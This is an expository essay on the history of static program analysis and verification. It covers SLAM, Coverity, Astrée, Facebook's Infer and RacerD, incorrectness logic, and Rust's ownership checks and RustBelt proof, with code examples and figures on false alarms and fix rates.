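Microsoft was able to check device drivers without requiring programmers to write annotations. Drivers are the programs through which an operating system controls printers, disks and other hardware. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) reports that driver bugs caused 85 per cent of crashes in Windows XP. Every driver calls the same Windows functions and must follow the same rules for using them, so Microsoft could write each rule once and check it on thousands of drivers. Its tool, Static Driver Verifier, was built around an analysis engine called SLAM.

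One rule says that a driver must acquire and release a lock in strict alternation. (A lock keeps two tasks from changing the same data at once.) The following lines, a shortened version of the example in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, obey the rule:

```
if (x > 0) acquire(lock);
count = count + 1;
if (x > 0) release(lock);
```

SLAM first builds an abstraction, a simplified program with the same branches and calls but only true-or-false variables. It starts with one variable, "the lock is held", which comes from the rule. No variable represents x, so each `if` may go either way. A model checker explores all the simplified program's states and finds a path that releases the lock without first acquiring it, which breaks the rule.

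This path is a possible counterexample, and SLAM tests it against the real code. The path requires `x > 0` to be false at the first line and true at the third, although `x` does not change in between. A theorem prover confirms that no value of `x` allows this. SLAM then refines the abstraction by adding a second variable, `x > 0`, taken from the failed path. In the new simplified program both branches go the same way, the model checker finds no violation, and SLAM has proved that these lines obey the rule. SLAM leaves the variable `count` out of the abstraction because the rule does not depend on it, and omitting such data lets the method handle whole drivers.

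The refinement cycle may never end, because ruling out one false path can expose another, so Microsoft stopped any check after 20 minutes. In one test of 100 drivers against 80 rules, the 8,000 checks took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, and more than 97 per cent ended in a proof or a reported bug. In the version released with Windows 7 in 2009, 90 per cent of the defects reported in drivers for an older Windows interface were real, as were 98 per cent of those for a newer one. The newer interface had an advantage because its designers wrote the rules while still designing it, and tried to change the interface where they could not express a rule naturally.

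Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2010) report in *SLAM2* that false alarms for the older kind of driver fell from 25.7 per cent to under 4 per cent between two versions of the engine. They count every check that ended without a useful answer as a false alarm, so their figures do not match the 90 per cent above. While building the new engine, they also found that the old one had sometimes reported a driver as verified when it was not, because its abstraction had left out runs that could happen. SLAM's method was sound on paper, but the trusted base also included the program that carried it out and the simplified, hand-written models of the Windows functions that drivers call.

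By 2009, software engineers and interns with no background in formal verification had written or revised about 150 of the tool's more than 210 rules, although a senior manager at Microsoft had once remarked that writing them took a PhD. Microsoft required its own Windows 7 drivers to be checked with the tool. After all the other tools had run, it found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, and Microsoft fixed them all.

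### Coverity and the correct reports that customers discarded

Coverity began selling a former research tool in 2002 and gave up soundness. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) explains that the tool follows paths through the code looking for broken rules, such as a routine that acquires a lock and never releases it. The tool could ignore constructs that produced too many false alarms or were hard to analyse, and in extreme cases it skipped whole files. Customers wrote no specifications and few if any annotations.

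False alarms still limited what Coverity could sell. In Bessey and colleagues' experience, a false-alarm rate above 30 per cent easily causes problems. People ignore the tool and, no longer trusting it, dismiss correct reports that are hard to follow, which lowers their trust further. Coverity aimed for less than 20 per cent in its established checks, and when it had to choose, it usually preferred raising fewer false alarms to finding more bugs. The order of the reports also mattered, because customers tended to dismiss the whole tool if the first three or so were false.

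These thresholds come from one company's sales and support work, not from an experiment, and they may have shifted since. In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, O'Callahan (2017) recalls that toolmakers took it for granted that false-alarm rates had to be low, but observes that some groups of developers had come to tolerate high ones, at least in certain fields.

Customers also rejected correct reports, so better analysis could not solve the whole problem. One programmer insisted that using memory after freeing it was fine, because the program had not allocated any more in between. Another maintained that the C standard allows a program to write one item past the end of an array, and after a heated argument proposed that they agree to disagree. Some people accepted that a bug was real but were unconcerned, reasoning that the program would crash and a customer would call.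 Coverity's staff learned to invite as many people as possible to the meeting where they presented results, hoping that a respected colleague would recognise the error and argue the case for them.

Managers had their own reasons to dislike correct reports. At one company, version 2.4 of Coverity's tool found about 2,400 errors, and the staff fixed about 1,200 of them. Version 3.6 then reported 3,600. The manager was furious that the upgrade had apparently undone the team's work, and wanted to know why the tool had missed so many errors the first time. Some customers therefore never upgraded. Coverity tried to keep the change in results below 5 per cent per release, which ruled out many improvements to the analysis.

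For years Coverity also dropped its checks for timing errors between simultaneous tasks, the same obscure errors for which Hoare had recommended proof in 1996. Such errors were not especially hard to find, but many users could not follow the explanations. A more powerful prover would not have solved that problem.

### Astrée and one style of aircraft software

By contrast, the École Normale Supérieure in Paris started work in 2001 on Astrée, an analyser designed to find every run-time error in flight-control software. Astrée uses abstract interpretation to prove that a C program has no such errors, which include division by zero, arithmetic overflow and array indexes out of range. Its developers also wanted as few false alarms as possible, and they achieved both goals by restricting the programs Astrée would accept.

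*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007; first presented in 2003) describes the restriction. The programs run a single endless loop that reads the sensors, computes, writes the outputs and waits for the next clock tick. They never request memory while running, do not use recursion, and use pointers only to pass variables to functions. Another program generates most of the code from control engineers' diagrams, so the same patterns recur throughout.

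The main test program had 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global variables, and had run for ten years without a run-time error, so in principle every alarm was false. An earlier version of the analyser raised 1,200. Blanchet and colleagues traced the alarms to their causes and added new kinds of description to the analyser, including the bounds on sums and differences that would settle the array reversal above. Tracking every pair among 10,000 variables would have taken far too long, so Astrée tracked small groups, averaging four variables each. Alarms fell to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. By November 2003, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the tool could prove the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, a program of this size, free of run-time errors in 80 minutes with no false alarms.

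Coverity's measure, the share of reports that are false, makes no sense here, because what matters to a user who must clear every alarm is the total. All 11 remaining alarms were presumably false, a rate of 100 per cent, yet an engineer can investigate 11 alarms. Researchers at École Normale Supérieure point out that an analyser that raises a false alarm on only 1 per cent of operations still leaves 1,000 alarms to investigate in a program with 100,000 operations.

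Airbus engineers also found that the result did not carry over automatically, even to similar code. Delmas and Souyris report in *Astrée* that the first run on a control program of about 200,000 lines raised 467 alarms. Many came from one small function that the program used repeatedly, where widening had made the intervals grow enormously. Airbus could not fix this itself, so the analyser's developers added an option to widen less often, and the count fell to 327. The engineers then turned to the next cause of alarms.

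Delmas and Souyris explain why they had to examine every alarm. Suppose an array has four items and the index may be anything from 0 to 10. Astrée warns about the write to the array, then continues as if the index had been between 0 and 3, because after a bad write anything could happen. A real bad write could set some other variable to zero and cause a division by zero on the next line, and Astrée would not warn about that division. The lack of warnings about later lines can therefore be relied on only once an engineer has shown that the alarm is false. The proof also depends on the input ranges that engineers supply and on their hand-written stand-ins for outside functions such as sine.

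### The dispute over soundness

Bessey and colleagues recall that unsoundness was controversial among researchers around 2000. Within ten years it was close to standard in commercial tools. The 2015 manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness* asked researchers to disclose what their analyses ignore and to measure the effect, for example by running the test programs and comparing the results with the analysis's predictions. None of the experts polled for the manifesto could point to a reliable survey of how often C and C++ programs use features that analysers tend to ignore, such as pointer arithmetic. Kiniry, Morkan and Denby had already built disclosure into a tool by extending a later version of ESC/Java to warn users when its reasoning might be unsound or incomplete.

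Astrée's makers thought it was not enough for an analyser to disclose that it could miss errors. The École Normale Supérieure calls reporting every potential error "a minimal requirement for safety critical software". *AstréeA*, a 2015 account of a related analyser, says Astrée had disproved the belief that sound tools for large programs raise too many false alarms to be useful.

The two camps disagree less about the facts than about what they want from an analyser. Astrée hardly contradicts the manifesto's verdict on realistic tools, since most C programs use the dynamic memory allocation and recursion that Astrée excludes. Coverity's customers paid for reports of bugs, and each correct report was useful whatever else the tool had missed. Airbus, however, wanted to rely on an empty report. If an analyser leaves some cases out, its bug reports lose little value, but before anyone can rely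 on an empty report, somebody has to check those cases by other means.

An incident at Coverity supports the advocates of soundness on this point. A fault in the early research version made the tool ignore most uses of arrays, and it went unnoticed for more than nine months because nothing showed that reports were missing. But the wrongly verified drivers at Microsoft show that tools designed to be sound can fail in this way too.

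Smaragdakis (2016), who co-wrote the manifesto, later proposed in slides to regain soundness with an analysis that gives results for only part of a program but guarantees every result it gives. The user then at least knows which parts the guarantee covers.

### Which tools spread

Coverity's tool spread furthest. By December 2009, about 700 customers with more than a billion lines of code between them had licensed it. It could usually find serious bugs in a new customer's code within a day. The company also spared customers tedious work by keeping a full-time team just to adapt the tool to the odd dialects of C that their compilers accepted.

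Giving up soundness alone doesn't explain this success. ESC/Java gave it up too, and its developers in the end recommended it for teaching. Astrée kept soundness and still found a market, though a much smaller one. AbsInt has sold it since 2009, and the reseller Indes' page *Astrée Sound Static code Analyzer* lists the car-parts maker Bosch Automotive Steering among its users.

A better explanation is who had to write the specification. ESC/Java's users wrote much of it themselves, as annotations. Coverity's rules came with the tool, Microsoft wrote the rules for drivers, and Astrée took most of its specification from the C standard. Four cases are too few to settle this, particularly as Coverity had a sales force and Microsoft could require its own teams to use the tool.

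Static Driver Verifier fell out of use despite that power. It was still part of Microsoft's *Static Tools Logo Test* for Windows 10 drivers, but Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier* page says that recent driver kits no longer include it. Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement* names CodeQL, which lets programmers query code as if it were a database, as the main replacement. Microsoft recommends CodeQL because new queries are easy to write, which is unrelated to proving that a driver obeys a rule.

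## How Facebook's Infer turned a proof method into a code-review tool, 2009 to 2026

In 2009 Cristiano Calcagno, Dino Distefano, Peter O'Hearn and Hongseok Yang published bi-abduction, a method that lets a tool infer the kind of annotations that ESC/Java's users had to write. That year Calcagno and Distefano founded Monoidics to sell Infer, an analyser built on the method. Imperial College London's case study *Infer*, submitted to Britain's national assessment of research, lists ARM, Airbus and Mitsubishi Electric among the company's customers. Facebook bought Monoidics's assets in July 2013 and hired its engineers.

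### Reasoning about one piece of memory at a time

Hoare's rule for assignment assumes that changing x does not change y. Pointers break this assumption. In the two lines below, [x] stands for the memory cell at the address stored in x.

```
[x] := 1
[y] := 2
```

x's cell ends up containing 1 if x and y hold different addresses, and 2 if they hold the same address. Programmers call the second case aliasing. It made proofs about pointers very laborious, because a proof had to state which pointers differ from which, and even ten pointers form 45 pairs.

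Separation logic, which O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others developed from about 2001, builds the missing information into the notation. O'Hearn (2019) explains in *Separation Logic* that the formula x ↦ 1 means that x holds the address of a cell containing 1. The separating conjunction P * Q, read as "P and separately Q", is true if the memory can be split into two parts, one that makes P true and one that makes Q true. So x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 2 implies that x and y hold different addresses, because a cell cannot belong to both parts. For the same reason, x ↦ 1 * x ↦ 1 is always false.

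The rule for writing to a cell can then ignore the rest of memory. It is {x ↦ –} [x] := 1 {x ↦ 1}, where the dash stands for any value. The frame rule extends a small fact like this to a larger memory:

```
     {P} c {Q}
-------------------
 {P * R} c {Q * R}
```

R, called the frame, describes memory that the code c does not touch. If R is y ↦ 2, the rule shows that writing 1 to x's cell leaves the 2 in y's cell unchanged. The rule would be false with an ordinary "and" in place of the *. Suppose x and y are two names for one cell that contains 0. Then x ↦ 0 and y ↦ 0 are both true, but writing 1 to that cell makes both false.

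Because of the frame rule, the specification of a procedure (a named piece of code that other code can call) only has to mention the memory that the procedure uses. At first people applied the logic with pencil and paper. Smallfoot, a research tool from 2005, automated part of the work, but its users had to write a precondition for every procedure, and it handled only simple data structures such as linked lists. By 2008 its successors could discover some preconditions and analyse Microsoft device drivers thousands of lines long.

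### Summaries that nobody has to write

Bi-abduction made it possible to analyse millions of lines. Suppose Infer is partway through a procedure and has established only that a ↦ 5. The next line calls another procedure, which needs b to point to a valid cell. Infer looks for two unknown formulas, A and F, that make the following true, where ⊢ means "guarantees":

```
a ↦ 5  *  A   ⊢   b ↦ –  *  F
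```

A is the missing memory, here b ↦ –, and F is the memory left over, here a ↦ 5. Infer adds A to the precondition of the procedure under analysis, because its callers must supply b. By the frame rule, F is still true after the call. When Infer reaches the end of the procedure, it stores the preconditions and postconditions it has found as the procedure's summary.

In 2017 Facebook published the summaries that Infer used to find a bug in DuckDuckGo's Android app. The code below is shortened and uses simpler names.

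```
Feed findFeed(String id) {
    Feed out = null;
    Cursor c = db.query(id);
    if (c.moveToFirst()) out = readFeed(c);
    return out;
}

void showFeed(Feed feed) {
    String url = feed.getUrl();
}

void openFeed(String id) {
    Feed feed = findFeed(id);
    showFeed(feed);
}
```

Infer analyses the first two procedures separately and stores these summaries:

| Procedure | Precondition | Postcondition |
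|---|---|---|
| findFeed | db points to a valid database | the result is null, or it points to a valid feed |
| showFeed | feed points to a valid feed | feed still points to a valid feed |

Infer derives showFeed's precondition by bi-abduction. It starts analyzing the procedure with no assumptions about memory, finds that getUrl needs a valid feed, and makes that a precondition of showFeed. In openFeed, Infer checks both possible results of findFeed, a valid feed and null. Null doesn't satisfy showFeed's precondition, so Infer fails to prove openFeed safe and reports an error. It does this without analyzing findFeed or showFeed again. A tool that checks one procedure at a time would miss the bug unless a programmer had annotated which values may be null.

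The same method works through much longer chains of calls. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, contained these lines:

```
revtm = X509_gmtime_adj(NULL, 0);
i = revtm->length + 1;
```

The procedure ASN1_TIME_adj, four levels of calls below the first line, returns null if it fails to get the time. Infer carries "may return null" from one procedure's summary to the next until it reaches the line that reads revtm's length. Its explanation of the error has 61 steps across eight procedures in six files.

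A procedure's summary does not depend on its callers, so after a change Infer need only reanalyze the procedures that changed and those that depend on them. A full analysis of OpenSSL's 300,000 lines took 22 minutes on one processor. After a programmer fixed the bug above, the new analysis took 41 seconds. *Moving Fast with Software Verification* (Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, 2015) reports that a complete run on Facebook's phone apps could take more than four hours. Facebook ran it every night to refresh the stored summaries, so that during the day Infer could comment on a proposed change within about ten minutes.

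This speed came with a much weaker guarantee than the underlying logic suggests. Infer's specification covered only null dereferences and leaks, which are failures to release memory or other resources after use. Calcagno and colleagues proved the underlying algorithm sound only for a mathematical model without simultaneous tasks or dynamic dispatch, where a program chooses between versions of a procedure as it runs. Android and iPhone apps use both constantly. They therefore warned that soundness does not mean Infer catches every bug. Infer could follow memory that a program requests as it runs, which Astrée excluded, but it was weak at arithmetic and array bounds, where Astrée was strong.

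### One analysis, two fix rates

Facebook used Infer on its phone apps first because mistakes there were harder to undo. The company could fix its website within hours but could not make people install a new version of an app.

In 2014 the Infer team ran the analyser every night on all the code of Facebook's Android app. They reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 reports to the developers who seemed best placed to deal with them. The developers fixed almost none of them, even though the team believed that fewer than 20 per cent of the reports were false alarms, which would have met Coverity's target.

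The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review, and the fix rate, the share of reports that developers act on, rose above 70 per cent. O'Hearn's slides for *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* present the two results side by side as "a stark lesson" and stress that the analysis was the same in both cases. Facebook's developers were less surprised than the Infer team. They explained that a report about old code forces a programmer to drop one problem and recall another, and often reaches someone who no longer works on that code. During review, the author already has the change in mind and expects criticism.

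Chance cannot explain the difference, because a fix rate of 70 per cent would have produced about 17 fixes from 25 reports. But the comparison was not a controlled experiment, and the kind of error reported changed along with the timing. The nightly list covered errors already in working code, while the comments normally covered only errors that a change had just introduced. If Hoare was right in 1996 that most errors left in working software hardly ever cause failures, the developers may have had good reason to ignore the nightly list. Facebook's experience doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better timing and how much from reporting bugs that mattered more.

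Facebook came to prefer the fix rate to the rate of false alarms, which it considered impossible to measure in a large program that changes all the time. For example, after several hours its engineers still could not tell whether any real run would trigger the OpenSSL bug, but an OpenSSL developer added a check for null anyway. The fix rate counts unnecessary checks that silence false alarms as well as real repairs, and it ignores missed errors. If a program has 1,000 errors and a tool reports ten, of which developers fix nine, the fix rate is 90 per cent.

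Facebook released Infer's source code in 2015, when it said developers were fixing around 80 per cent of the tool's reports, or hundreds a month. By 2019 they had resolved more than 100,000. Some of the fixes were to code already in use, and Infer's more than 30 kinds of report include simple style rules as well as potential crashes. Imperial College London therefore slightly overstates the figure when it describes these as bugs that Facebook fixed before they reached production.

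Nearly all of these figures come from Facebook or from people who built Infer. The university's case study repeats them, and the university had its own interest in showing that its research had an impact. The case study also cites Uber's statement that null-pointer crashes in its apps fell by an order of magnitude, but Uber was using several tools, so the statement does not show how much Infer contributed. The figures may still be right, and a company has little reason to keep paying for a tool that its programmers ignore. But the figures are much better evidence that programmers accepted Infer than that their apps became safe.

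### RacerD and Zoncolan

The team at Facebook began work on RacerD, an analysis within Infer, in early 2016. It looks for data races, in which two simultaneous tasks use the same piece of memory and at least one of them writes to it. The team originally aimed to prove automatically that Facebook's Android classes (the units that make up a Java program) were free of races, and to keep them that way as the code changed.

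About ten months later, the engineers working on the Android app's News Feed heard about the project. They were about to divide the app's work among simultaneous tasks, which affected hundreds of classes written to run one task at a time. They needed a tool much sooner than the team had planned to release one. They wanted fast, actionable reports and an analysis that followed chains of calls, but they did not need proof that the tool had found every race. The team gave up on proving that code was free of races and built what the engineers had asked for.

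O'Hearn and two colleagues later proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of RacerD reports only real races. This is a completeness result. They did not prove soundness, which would mean that it misses no races.

Developers made more than 2,500 fixes in response to RacerD in the year to March 2018. They fixed about 50 per cent of the problems it reported, a lower rate than for Infer's other reports, but said they valued the reports because races are hard to track down by other means. Coverity, by contrast, had dropped such checks for years. Benjamin Jaeger, an Android engineer at Facebook, said splitting up the News Feed's work would not have been tenable without Infer.

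Over the same year, Facebook observed only three Android data races that RacerD had missed, all because of mistakes in the tool's own code. That is encouraging for an analysis that comes with no guarantee about missed errors. But people are especially likely to overlook races that a tool has missed, because a race may need two tasks to coincide within a tiny fraction of a second, and the resulting crash may not reveal its cause.

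For security, Facebook built a separate analyser, Zoncolan, which checks more than 100 million lines of website code in under 30 minutes. It traces data from inputs that an attacker controls to operations where that data could do harm. In one example, a page that adds a member to a group builds the web address for its request from a member number that the browser supplies. An attacker could supply `../../users/delete_user/` as the number, and the request would delete the user's account. Zoncolan traces the number from the browser to the address and reports the flaw.

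Facebook tolerated more false alarms here because a missed security error could do much more harm. It also sent reports to different people depending on how reliable each kind of report was. The most reliable kinds went straight to the programmer as comments, less certain ones went to a security engineer on call, and the rest stayed on a list for specialists to search. This reduced the conflict between false alarms and missed errors, since Facebook could keep the doubtful reports without sending them to ordinary programmers.

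Facebook found that Zoncolan detected 43.3 per cent of severe security bugs, more than either manual reviews or outsiders reporting bugs for rewards. That percentage covers only bugs that somebody found, so if as many again had gone unnoticed, Zoncolan's share of the total would have been under 22 per cent. Facebook also knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have caught but missed. It had learned of them through other security work, such as reviews and rewards, so there may have been more.

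### Google's simpler checks

According to Facebook's 2017 account, a Google team reported using checks of single procedures widely but, unlike Facebook, avoiding analysis across procedures at scale. Some Google teams built deeper analyses for limited uses, such as Android apps. According to the 2026 survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, an analyser must meet a standard for the quality of its reports before Google deploys it on Tricorder, its analysis platform, so developers do not have to sort through poor warnings afterwards.

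Facebook defended its more complex approach by examining 100 recent fixes in each of several categories. Most of the fixed null dereferences in Java code, and most of the data races, involved more than one procedure, so a tool that checks procedures one at a time would have missed them. This is good evidence that deeper analysis finds bugs that programmers care about. It doesn't show that Google chose badly, because the sample contains only bugs that Infer reported, and programmers can make a local check more powerful by adding annotations. Both companies delivered reports during code review. Facebook's fix rates, 0 per cent for reports delivered outside code review and 70 per cent for those delivered during it, suggest that this may matter more than the depth of the analysis.

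### A logic for finding errors

Separation logic, the theory behind Infer, proves that code is free of certain errors, but Facebook used Infer to find errors. A proof could fail because of a real error or a weakness in the prover, so Infer used rules of thumb to decide which failures to report. In 2020 O'Hearn published *Incorrectness Logic*, which provides a separate theory for finding errors.

Where a Hoare triple {P} c {Q} makes a claim about every run that starts in P, O'Hearn's triple [P] c [Q] means that every state in Q is one that c can actually reach from some state in P. Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, contrast the two on a one-line program:

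```
if x is even then y := 42
```

Suppose y is 0 at the start. The incorrectness triple [y = 0] c [y = 42 and x is even] is true, because the program ends with y equal to 42 for any even x. The Hoare triple with the same conditions is false, because an odd x leaves y at 0. Hoare's logic can prove the vaguer postcondition "y = 0 or y = 42", which covers every run. That postcondition is false in O'Hearn's logic, because it includes impossible results, such as y = 42 with x = 1. If setting y to 42 caused a crash, the incorrectness triple would prove that the crash can happen, while the Hoare triple with the vaguer postcondition would not show whether it can.

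An analyser that uses Hoare's logic to prove a program correct can leave out details, but it must cover every path. O'Hearn's logic proves that a bug exists, so the analyser can skip paths as long as it is accurate about the ones it covers. Checking only a few passes through each loop, as ESC/Java did, is therefore unsound in Hoare's logic but allowed in O'Hearn's, because skipping the other passes cannot create a false alarm.

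Applying this to single procedures would produce many unwanted warnings, because any procedure that writes to the address x will crash if x is null. *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes latent errors, which depend on what the caller does, from manifest errors, which can occur whatever the caller does. Its analyser, Pulse-X, reports null dereferences only when they are manifest, with a few exceptions. It stores the latent ones in summaries, because a caller that passes null can turn a latent error into a manifest one. Le and colleagues proved that a manifest error can occur in some run of the whole program, provided the program uses the procedure.

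They tried Pulse-X and Infer on an old version of OpenSSL, for which they could see which bugs developers had since fixed.

| Tool | Reports | Since fixed | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer | 80 | 39 | 49% |
| Pulse-X | 26 | 19 | 73% |

Pulse-X had the better fix rate but found fewer than half as many of the bugs that developers fixed as Infer did. The two tools had only eight fixed bugs in common, so together they found 50. Infer therefore missed at least 11 real bugs, and Pulse-X at least 31. These figures cover a single program, but measurements of how much such tools miss are rare. Le and colleagues also looked for 15 bugs that Infer had found in 2015 and that OpenSSL's developers had then fixed. The newer version of Infer reported only four of them, and Le and colleagues did not know why.

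On a newer version of OpenSSL, Pulse-X made 30 reports. Le and colleagues judged that 15 were real bugs, and OpenSSL's maintainers agreed and fixed them all. Ten others were probably false alarms, despite the theorem. The theorem assumes that the analyser has an accurate description of what every procedure does, but OpenSSL calls library procedures whose code Pulse-X could not read. Suppressing every report that involved such procedures would have removed all the false alarms that Le and colleagues saw, but also the reports of five of the 15 real bugs. So a proof that a tool raises no false alarms depends on its assumptions just as much as a proof that it misses no errors does.

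### Infer in 2025 and 2026

Meta (formerly Facebook) added a slightly relaxed version of the rule for manifest errors to Infer's Pulse analyser. This cut false alarms enough for Meta to switch on Pulse's null-pointer checks in production, where the fix rate was over 80 per cent. Pulse has since replaced the original analyser, which Infer's *Biabduction* page marks as deprecated and the release notes for Infer 1.3.0 list as removed. Pulse still uses bi-abduction to compute its summaries, but it uses them to prove that bugs exist, whereas Infer began as a tool for proving that errors were absent. Version 1.3.0 also offers an optional feature that combines the two kinds of reasoning.

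Infer remains in heavy use. According to the 2023 Infer Practitioners Workshop, Meta's programmers were fixing thousands of bugs a month before the code was merged. *An LLVM frontend for Infer for Swift analysis* (POPL 2026) describes extending Infer to Swift, which Meta increasingly uses for its iPhone apps. Version 1.3.0 adds support for Python and experimental support for Rust.

Vanegue, Villard and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Termination Proving*, extended Pulse to find programs that run forever, a fault that Hoare's triples and ordinary type systems both leave out. Their analyser, Pulse∞, looks for a description of the program's state that recurs. A simple case is the following loop, which continues as long as x is not zero:

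```
int x = 1, y = 0;
while (x) y++;
```

The value of y changes on every pass, but "x = 1" stays true, and x alone decides whether the loop continues, so Pulse∞ reports an infinite loop. Vanegue and colleagues ran it on more than 100 million lines of code, including code at Meta and the financial data company Bloomberg. They found over 30 previously unknown faults and 203 false alarms, so about one report in eight was real. Coverity's customers would have given up on a tool with that proportion of false alarms, but a specialist could work through about two false alarms per million lines.

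*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* criticises Tricorder and Infer for analysing each change without learning from earlier results or from tests of the running program. *Supercharging Infer*, a 2024 PLDI talk, describes how engineers at WhatsApp, which Meta owns, tackled the second problem by giving Infer data from test runs of WhatsApp's server.

AI agents could check their repairs with these analysers, as they can with type checkers. Le and colleagues used Pulse-X this way to check a person's repair. They had proposed a fix for a memory leak in OpenSSL, but a maintainer worried that it would free the same memory twice and suggested a different one. They ran Pulse-X on the maintainer's version and found that it still leaked, and the maintainer then accepted the original fix. Stored summaries would make such repeated checks fast for an agent.

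Some of what Facebook learned about programmers would also not apply to agents. Interrupting an agent with a report about old code isn't a problem, so the nightly list that failed in 2014 might work well if agents received it. But the fix rate would become less informative, because it reflected the quality of reports only when developers refused to act on poor ones. An agent told to clear every warning would push the rate towards 100 per cent whether the warnings were true or false.

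## Rust's memory-safety checks, 2010 to 2026

Infer looks for memory errors in languages that allow them. Rust's compiler rejects any program it cannot show to be free of memory errors. Mozilla announced Rust in 2010 and released a stable version in 2015. Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to, for example after freeing that memory for other uses. Java and many other languages achieve this largely with a garbage collector, a part of the running program that finds unused memory and frees it. Garbage collection can cause delays that are often too long for operating systems and browsers, so programmers wrote these in C or C++ and freed memory by hand. Rust gives programmers similar control over memory without a garbage collector.

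### Owners, borrowers and lifetimes

The C program below stores two scores, then asks for more room to add a third.

```c
int *scores = malloc(2 * sizeof(int));
scores[0] = 7;
scores[1] = 9;
int *first = &scores[0];
scores = realloc(scores, 3 * sizeof(int));
scores[2] = 10;
printf("%d\n", *first);    /* may read freed memory */
```

If there is no space after the old block, realloc copies the scores elsewhere and frees the block, but `first` still holds the old address. The last line may print 7, or it may print whatever the program has since stored there. Tests can pass for years because the result depends on what else is in memory. The Rust version is:

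```rust
let mut scores = vec![7, 9];
let first = &scores[0];
scores.push(10);
println!("{}", first);
```

Here `vec!` makes a list that can grow, and `push` adds an item, moving the list if it needs more room. The compiler rejects the third line.

The compiler's checks are based on ownership. Every value has one owner, in this case the variable `scores`, and Rust frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. Passing the value to another function or task transfers ownership, and the compiler then rejects any further use of the old variable. Other code can also borrow a value, which means using it temporarily without owning it. Any number of borrowers may read the value at once, but a borrower may change it only when there are no other borrowers.

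The `&` on the second line creates a reading borrow. Its lifetime, the stretch of the program in which it must stay valid, lasts until the final line, where the program uses `first`. But `push` changes the list during that lifetime, which breaks the rule. If the programmer swaps the last two lines, the borrow ends before the list changes and the compiler accepts the program.

Like ESC/Java, the compiler checks one function at a time, so it relies on each function's declaration to learn how long the result stays valid. Default rules settle this for most functions. The following one needs an annotation, because its result could come from either input:

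```rust
fn longer<'a>(x: &'a str, y: &'a str) -> &'a str {
    if x.len() > y.len() { x } else { y }
}
```

The label `'a` names a lifetime that the inputs and the result share, so a caller must keep both pieces of text for as long as it uses the result.

The same rule prevents the data races that RacerD looks for, because one task cannot change a value while another is using it. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a task that builds a list and sends it to another task. If the first task's code then adds an item to the list, the compiler rejects the program because that task no longer owns the list.

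The checker also raises false alarms. This program is harmless:

```rust
let mut scores = vec![7, 9];
let a = &mut scores[0];
let b = &mut scores[1];
*a += 1;
*b += 1;
```

`&mut` creates a borrow that can change the value. The two borrows are of different items, so they cannot interfere with each other. But the checker treats each as a borrow of the whole list, so it rejects the program for having two mutable borrows of the list at once.

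### What Rust promises

Safe Rust is code that compiles without using `unsafe`, the keyword that permits operations the compiler can't check. It has no memory errors or data races, provided that its trusted base (the unsafe code beneath it, the compiler and the hardware) is correct.

Rust's memory-safety guarantee does not cover wrong answers, crashes, deadlocks or memory leaks. For example, the compiler accepts a program that reads the sixth item of a two-item list. When the program runs, it checks the position and stops, which Rust programmers call a panic. Java's run-time check on storing objects in arrays is a similar compromise. A deadlock, in which two tasks wait forever for locks the other holds, breaks no rule about memory.

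Leaks are a more surprising omission, because ownership normally frees memory automatically. In 2015 programmers discovered a flaw nicknamed the Leakpocalypse. Safe code can create two values that each keep the other alive, so Rust never cleans them up. At the time, a library function for starting tasks relied on this clean-up to make the program wait until a task had finished with borrowed memory. If a program leaked the object that triggered the wait, the task could go on using freed memory. Jung and colleagues note that each library involved seemed safe on its own. Rust's developers withdrew the function and kept the language sound partly by deciding that leaks are not among the errors it must prevent in safe code.

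Rust's rules also don't cover a Rust program's output. Wasmtime, for instance, is a Rust program that uses a component called Cranelift to translate untrusted code into machine code, which it then runs inside a sandbox. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports two flaws in Cranelift that could let such code escape. The Rust compiler checks how Cranelift uses memory, but not how the machine code generated by Cranelift uses it.

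### What unsafe permits

Inside an `unsafe` block, a programmer may do a few things that the compiler can't check, such as following a raw pointer, calling a C function or changing a global variable. The compiler's other checks still apply. The function below uses such a block to lend out two items of a list at once, as the harmless program above tried to do.

```rust
fn pair(list: &mut Vec<i32>, i: usize, j: usize)
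    -> (&mut i32, &mut i32) {
    assert!(i != j && i < list.len() && j < list.len());
    let p = list.as_mut_ptr();
    unsafe { (&mut *p.add(i), &mut *p.add(j)) }
}
```

The `assert!` line stops the program unless i and j are two different positions in the list. Callers of `pair` don't need `unsafe` and cannot misuse the function. But if someone deletes the condition `i != j`, a caller in safe Rust can obtain two mutable borrows of the same item without a compiler error. That mistake is outside the `unsafe` block, so a reviewer who searches for `unsafe` finds where to start reading but has to read the surrounding code too.

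Miri is a Rust tool that runs a program and checks for memory errors and other undefined behaviour. Its documentation defines code as sound if no safe code can trigger undefined behaviour in it. Miri can prove that code is unsound by detecting such behaviour during a run, but it cannot prove that code is sound, because it checks only the runs that somebody tries.

Jung and colleagues set out to supply the missing proof that Rust's type system is sound. The usual method, progress and preservation, assumes a fixed set of rules, but every Rust library that contains unsafe code in effect adds rules of its own. They therefore returned to Milner's older approach of giving each type a meaning, and stated the meanings in a form of separation logic, in which owning a value amounts to having the right to a separate part of memory.

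Their proof has three parts. The first shows that the type system's ordinary rules are true under these meanings. The second shows that if every part of a program satisfies its type, the program never makes an invalid memory access and has no data races. The third covers libraries. RustBelt uses the types a library offers its users to derive a statement that somebody must prove about the unsafe code inside. Library writers don't have to invent a specification, but they still have to do the proof. Jung and colleagues did it for versions of about ten standard tools, including locks and shared pointers, and a proof assistant checked every step.

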